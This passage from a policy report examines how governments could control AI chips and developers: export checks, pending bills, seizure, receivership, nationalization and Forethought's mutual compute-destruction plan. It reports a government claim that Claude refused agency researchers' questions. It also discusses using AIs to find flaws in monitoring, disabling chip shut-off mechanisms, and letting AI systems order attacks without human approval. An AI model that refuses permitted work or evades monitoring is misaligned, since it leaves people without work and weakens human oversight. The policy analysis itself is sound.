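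Inspectors also need the host country's permission. In 2022, the Commerce Department announced that it would automatically consider restricting the companies concerned if a foreign government prevented a requested check. Under the new rule, Commerce may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such threats can make a government cooperate, but BIS still needs to know which building to inspect.

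BIS leaves most of the checking to sellers and data centers. They know their customers better than officials do, and they risk losing access to American chips if they lie. But they also earn money from each sale, and an honest company may lose business to one that asks fewer questions. BIS will also spend more time reviewing license applications, because it must now consider case by case many sales that previously needed no license.

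Several bills would give BIS more staff or more information, or limit its discretion. None had become law by the beginning of December 2026.

| Bill | Main effect | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires location checks and reports of diversion | House committee approved it in March 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives BIS clear power over rented compute | House passed it in January 2026 |
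| AI Overwatch Act | Lets Congress block chip sales to China and other adversaries | House committee approved it in January 2026 |
| SAFE Chips Act | Blocks licences for more powerful chips for at least 30 months | Senators introduced it in December 2025 |
| BIS STRENGTH Act | Adds staff | House members were promoting it in January 2026 |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 (Roll Call, 2026). Reuters reported in November that Congress might add the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which was expected to pass in December. Any of these bills that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

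The Remote Access Security Act would help settle the doubts about BIS's authority over data centers. The Chip Security Act would help inspectors decide where to go, because a chip that stopped responding or reported from the wrong country would warrant a visit. SIA (2026), the American chip industry's association, opposes the bill because it considers the required mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible. Nvidia's own software and the demonstration on the H100 have weakened that objection for rough location checks, but it is stronger for any mechanism that must resist a determined state. Neither kind of check would reveal who was renting a chip that had stayed in its authorized location.

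### Data center operators as a legal lever

For rented chips, the company that runs the data center is the most useful source of information. It has the contracts, can see how many chips each customer uses, and can cut a customer off within minutes. According to one study, American firms operate 48% of data center projects outside the United States, measured by investment value. The US government can demand records from these operators' parent companies or fine them under American law without first persuading the host government, though local privacy law may restrict what they can hand over.

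The 48% American share measures the value of projects rather than the number of AI chips, so a large site for ordinary business software raises it without adding to the compute that an overseer worries about. The operators most likely to rent to Chinese developers may also be in the other 52%. BIS can influence these companies because they need American chips, but its influence is greatest before they buy. Once a foreign operator has its servers, BIS can refuse it new chips and blacklist it, as it did with Megaspeed, but the existing servers keep running.

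## Takeover, receivership and seizure of AI assets

A government would have to seize the hardware, take control of the company or disable the chips to stop a blacklisted operator from running its existing servers, or a developer from training while its fines add up. Governments have seized smuggled chips, taken over banks and intervened at a Dutch chipmaker. As far as public records show, no frontier AI developer has gone into receivership.

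These measures differ in who ends up in control and how the owner can respond. The table shows how American law usually treats each one, except for the last row, which no ordinary law covers.

| Measure | Legal trigger | Who gains control | Court review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture | The property's link to a crime or customs violation | The government, as owner | Before the government gets title, if anyone contests it | None, though some innocent owners can recover their property |
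| Receivership | Insolvency, serious mismanagement or a ground in a special statute | A receiver, who runs the company or its assets | Before a court appointment; mostly afterwards for banks | Whatever is left after debts |
| Emergency direction | A defence or supply need | Owners keep the company but must follow certain orders | Usually after the order | Payment for goods the government orders |
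| Public ownership | A purchase or an act of Congress | The government, as owner | Courts can review the legal authority and the price | Fair payment for any property taken |
| Physical disabling | A breach of an agreement between states | Nobody | Too late to prevent it | No settled rule |

### Forfeiture of smuggled chips

Agents who find smuggled chips can seize them with a warrant, but this gives the government only possession. To own them, the government must win forfeiture, either as part of a criminal sentence or in a civil case against the chips themselves, which does not require a conviction. Many forfeiture statutes protect owners who knew nothing of the crime, though several customs and export statutes protect them less.

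Forfeiture works well for the few chips that agents can reach. In Operation Gatekeeper, they seized more than $30 million of equipment, or about 1,100 chips at the Hsu case's price of roughly $28,000 each. If each chip counts as one H100 equivalent, that is less than 0.2% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China. American agents cannot seize servers already running in a Chinese data center. Prosecutors would also struggle to use forfeiture against a cloud company that had rented out its chips without knowing what the customer was doing.

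### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not AI chips. Wingtech, a Chinese company, has owned it since 2019. The case is still a useful precedent because a minister and a court used different powers to restrain the same technology company at almost the same time.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which nobody had used since 1952, to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that he could block or reverse harmful decisions by the company while normal production continued, and the parties could object in court. Nexperia needed his approval to relocate operations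 or dismiss executives for up to a year, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025).

Karremans set out his reasons in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He wrote that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had been moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company that Zhang controlled. He also insisted that the state was supervising Nexperia and had not taken it over.

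On October 1, several Nexperia directors applied to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam appeal court that handles disputes within companies. The chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that this was not expropriation, because Yuching Holding still owns the shares. Yuching kept control of one share, which lets it attend shareholders' meetings and see company information.

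The court's measures were legally separate from the minister's order, but in practice each supported the other. The state joined the court case to explain its order, and Karremans later cited the court's measures as one reason he could safely suspend that order. He suspended it on November 19, 2025, after China had restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants and some manufacturers had run out of chips and stopped production. Nexperia still had to tell him about any equipment or knowledge it moved between sites.

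The court's temporary measures have lasted more than a year. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber upheld them and ordered a full investigation. An adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court later recommended letting five of the chamber's rulings stand, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal*.

Techzine's *Nexperia denies that it intends to harm Wingtech shareholders* reports that Nexperia's Chinese manufacturing division operates independently of the European headquarters, which received a $60 million loan from a Dutch national lender. Wingtech sued Nexperia entities and managers in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026) adds that a Chinese court froze assets worth about $321 million in August, and that another court barred several Nexperia entities and managers from transferring shares or intellectual property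 on November 2. The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that Nexperia has sued Wingtech in turn, for an amount Wingtech puts at $2 billion.

The court-appointed managers want Wingtech to keep the Chinese operations and want outside investors to take majority control of the rest of Nexperia. Wingtech calls this expropriation, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen* reports that the managers are nevertheless gauging investors' interest.

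In November the Enterprise Chamber also barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily operations and ordered it to withdraw certain claims in China, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026). Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. The question of compensation also remains unsettled.

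The Enterprise Chamber could quickly transfer the votes in a Dutch holding company, but it could not make factories in China follow the new managers. A receiver for an AI developer with data centers in several countries could have the same trouble, and staff at a foreign site could copy the weights while the courts were still deciding the case.

### The threat to direct Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Defense Department) threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had insisted on limits on how the government could use its models. The 1950 act mainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and pay industry to expand. The act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

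jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, notes that it is still unclear how the act could have applied to terms of service. The blogger, who worked on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, sees a particular difficulty with orders for a changed model. Demanding early delivery of an existing model would resemble the act's usual uses. Demanding a version that no longer refuses certain requests would force the company to make a new product, which the government could not easily specify.

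The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, under two statutes, instead of carrying out the threat. The statutes let the department keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts but give it no control over the company, its chips or its model weights.

Two courts then reached opposite results on the same facts. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a judge in California found one designation to be unlawful retaliation. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the difference to the wording of the statutes. The statute in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any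 person", even one with no hostile intent. The Washington majority also excused the department for skipping procedures it should have followed before the designation.

The government's evidence included an occasion when Anthropic's model Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had also said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The Department of War argued that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths, and the court found that concern reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the second statute required malicious intent too.

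Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 13, 2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as binding unless a court or agency changes it.

The government's complaint was that Anthropic restricted its models too much. An administration could therefore use powers intended to control reckless developers to remove safeguards as well as impose them. Anthropic also waited almost six months for its first final ruling, a long time for a company whose customers can switch to a rival's model immediately.

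### What a bank receiver can do

Receivership works fastest for American banks. On Friday, March 10, 2023, California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. By Monday, customers could withdraw their money from a temporary "bridge bank" under FDIC control. Two weeks later, First Citizens Bank took over the deposits and loans. The FDIC offered staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their normal pay.

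Banking law makes this speed possible. Regulators can close a bank that is insolvent or unsafe without waiting for a bankruptcy petition. The FDIC then takes over the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers all at once and can cancel burdensome contracts. Courts generally cannot halt its work, although a bank can challenge the FDIC's appointment as receiver and creditors can sue over their claims. Shareholders are paid last and usually get nothing.

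None of this applies to an AI developer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a similar procedure, but only for other financial companies. An insolvent developer would go to an ordinary bankruptcy court, where the existing managers usually stay in charge unless the judge appoints a trustee because of fraud or gross mismanagement. If a solvent developer defied a regulator, the AI laws in the EU, California and New York would allow fines and, in the EU, restrictions on its models, but not a takeover, which would require new legislation.

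### A hypothetical receivership

Suppose a legislature has done so. A developer owns 20,000 H100s, rents another 80,000 from cloud companies and has a trillion-parameter model. It has run out of money or defied an order to stop training, and a receiver arrives to take over.

The receiver has to freeze transfers first. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in about 13 minutes, so the receiver cannot give advance notice. Court orders would have to reach the developer, its cloud companies and its banks at the same time, while engineers cut outgoing transfers and revoked passwords. The FDIC also prepares bank takeovers in secret, but bank supervisors already have access to the bank's records, whereas an AI regulator that knew only what developers currently report would not know which accounts to lock.

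The receiver can secure the 20,000 chips that the developer owns by posting guards and counting the chips carefully. The other 80,000 belong to the cloud companies. The receiver can take over the rental contracts and tell those companies to accept only its instructions, but only while it pays the rent, which at $2.50 per chip-hour is $4.8 million a day. If the payments stop, the cloud companies can rent the chips to anyone, including a new company founded by the developer's former staff. Most receivers would face this problem on a larger scale, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

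The receiver also needs an inventory of every copy of the weights. If the model takes 16 chips to run, 80,000 chips could hold 5,000 copies, and there would be backups and earlier versions elsewhere. Access logs may show who downloaded other copies, unless somebody has deleted the logs. When the FDIC moves a deposit to a new bank, the old bank no longer has it, and the books must balance. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the receiver has no similar check and could find all 5,000 copies without being able to prove that there were no others.

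Meanwhile, hospitals and government offices may depend on the model, so the receiver could stop training but keep answering requests, much as the bridge bank kept accounts open. If research took half of the compute, which was roughly its share at OpenAI in 2025, this would cut the rent to about $2.4 million a day. Banks pay into an insurance fund that covers such costs, but a receiver for an insolvent AI developer would need public money or a levy on other developers. To keep the service running, the receiver would also have to leave the weights on thousands of machines and accept some risk of theft.

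Extra pay might keep most engineers for a few weeks, but it would probably do less to keep senior researchers. Many of them are already rich, jhallard writes, and can move straight to a rival because California lacks non-compete agreements. In jhallard's imagined government takeover, three or four important people leave within a month, and whole teams slow down because much of what those people knew was never written down. This is one insider's scenario, but Meta's experience supports it somewhat. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals at enormous cost and, when jhallard wrote, still had not caught up with those companies. If top researchers cannot easily rebuild what they had at their old laboratory, a receiver who takes over a laboratory after they have left may do worse.

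Finally, the receiver has to sell, transfer or destroy the assets. A bankruptcy trustee is supposed to get the best return for creditors, but the most dangerous model may fetch the highest price, and the most likely buyers are rival developers. The frozen model would also lose value during a slow sale, because a free open-weight equivalent could appear within months. Destroying the weights protects the public only if the inventory included every copy. The statute would need to specify whether safety takes priority over repaying creditors, and who compensates them if it does.

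### Public ownership and indirect control

The receiver could instead transfer the developer to the state. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Schneier and Sanders propose doing this if investors abandon the two companies. They argue that the companies may never make a lasting profit, because frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones, but that the companies' work would still be useful to the public.

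Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under the oversight of Congress. The computing side would operate like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what it could charge. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and investors and executives would not get generous payouts. The government could then limit training runs according to their cost and public benefit, instead of letting companies duplicate each other's work.

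The proposal is a plan for a market crash, so it would not reach a developer that was dangerous but profitable. jhallard's point about staff also applies to it. jhallard estimates that a top researcher may earn 50 times as much as a good one. Schneier and Sanders accept that people who want more than civil-service pay will leave, and hope that the public mission will keep others. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. These examples do not show that a state can keep a laboratory at the frontier.

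A government that owned the leading models would also be their regulator and one of their largest users. Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight to prevent abuse, but a commenter under their essay predicted that the current administration would use the companies for authoritarian control. The worry applies to later administrations too, since each would inherit ownership.

Indirect control is the main alternative. A government can demand inspections, set security rules, approve customers or limit training without buying anything or running a laboratory. This avoids the purchase price and keeps companies competing, and the government can relax a rule that turns out badly. jhallard's essay lists many possible pressures, including redirecting chip deliveries, guaranteeing loans in return for board seats, and speeding up or delaying researchers' visas.

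Such pressure can be harder to challenge than a formal takeover. A company whose permits keep arriving late may have no single decision to take to court and no claim for compensation. Clear statutory powers, with a stated trigger and quick review, would be safer than informal threats. jhallard also thinks that pressure could ruin a laboratory by driving away investors and researchers before the government gained control. But if AI takes over more of the research, laboratories will depend on fewer people, so the loss of expertise will matter less. Governments will also find laboratories easier to control, which will make the concentration of power a greater concern.

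### Equity stakes and operational control

A government can own part of a company without being able to direct it. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* describes very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, which would probably require an act of Congress. Other shareholders could outvote the government on everything, but it would have a financial interest in the release of models it was supposed to review. The government also owns 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, whose shares are up nearly 400%, but investment returns do not help an overseer find chips or inspect training runs.

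A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. According to Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of half their shares into a public fund run by seven commissioners. The fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the AI businesses are worth about $14 trillion, and would pay out 5%, or $350 billion, a year. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies typically pay no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to make these payments, gradually losing its stake.

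He would rather have a "golden share", which gives its holder control rights regardless of how much of the company they own. The US government has one in US Steel. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto a transfer of weights abroad or send inspectors into data centers, if its terms said so. It would bring in little revenue, and a government could abuse the veto as easily as any other power. Control is separated from ownership even further at Nexperia, where the administrator has nearly all the votes without owning any of the company.

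### Destroying compute after a breach

Plan A's final safeguard is to destroy hardware instead of taking it over. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", as Forethought describes it, the United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If either country detected a breach, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's data centers.

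The plan needs such a drastic threat because it pauses software while letting hardware grow. Total compute rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway advance in AI software about five times faster:

*speed-up = 5^(log10 of the growth in compute)*

An advance that would have taken a year at the start of the pause would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. Forethought worries that detecting a violation could take a few days, and such a delay would matter more the longer the pause lasts. A cheating country might also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring system. Forethought suggests requiring AI models everywhere to refuse this work, but the people who strengthen the monitoring have to study the same flaws.

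Even if a breach were detected promptly, the other side would have to act quickly. The country in breach could have secretly disabled the shut-off mechanism in its chips, or could fly in troops to defend its data centers. A third power would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe by itself, and China and Europe could cheat together against the United States.

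Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence discourages each side from striking first, because the other would strike back. Plan A requires a country to strike first, knowing it will lose its own data centers in return. The attacks would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the new robot industry, or the country in breach could soon rebuild. A president would have to accept certain economic ruin to avert a risk that advisers might still be debating.

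China would have a further reason not to enforce the deal. Under Plan A, China would have 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States 35%. Both would also keep older chips in storage, beyond the reach of an attack, with China holding 8% of those chips and the United States 80%. Enforcing the deal would therefore reduce China's compute from a little over half of America's to a tenth of it. This objection is persuasive because it would hold even if detection were instant and every missile hit its target. A government convinced that a runaway advance would kill everyone might accept the loss anyway, but Plan A would need every government to remain convinced for a decade.

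One possible fix, which Forethought raises, is to let highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more credible but a false alarm far more dangerous. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be almost 10%. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software advance slowly, which would leave less compute to destroy if the agreement failed. But software leaks more easily to covert projects, whose hidden chips neither country could target.
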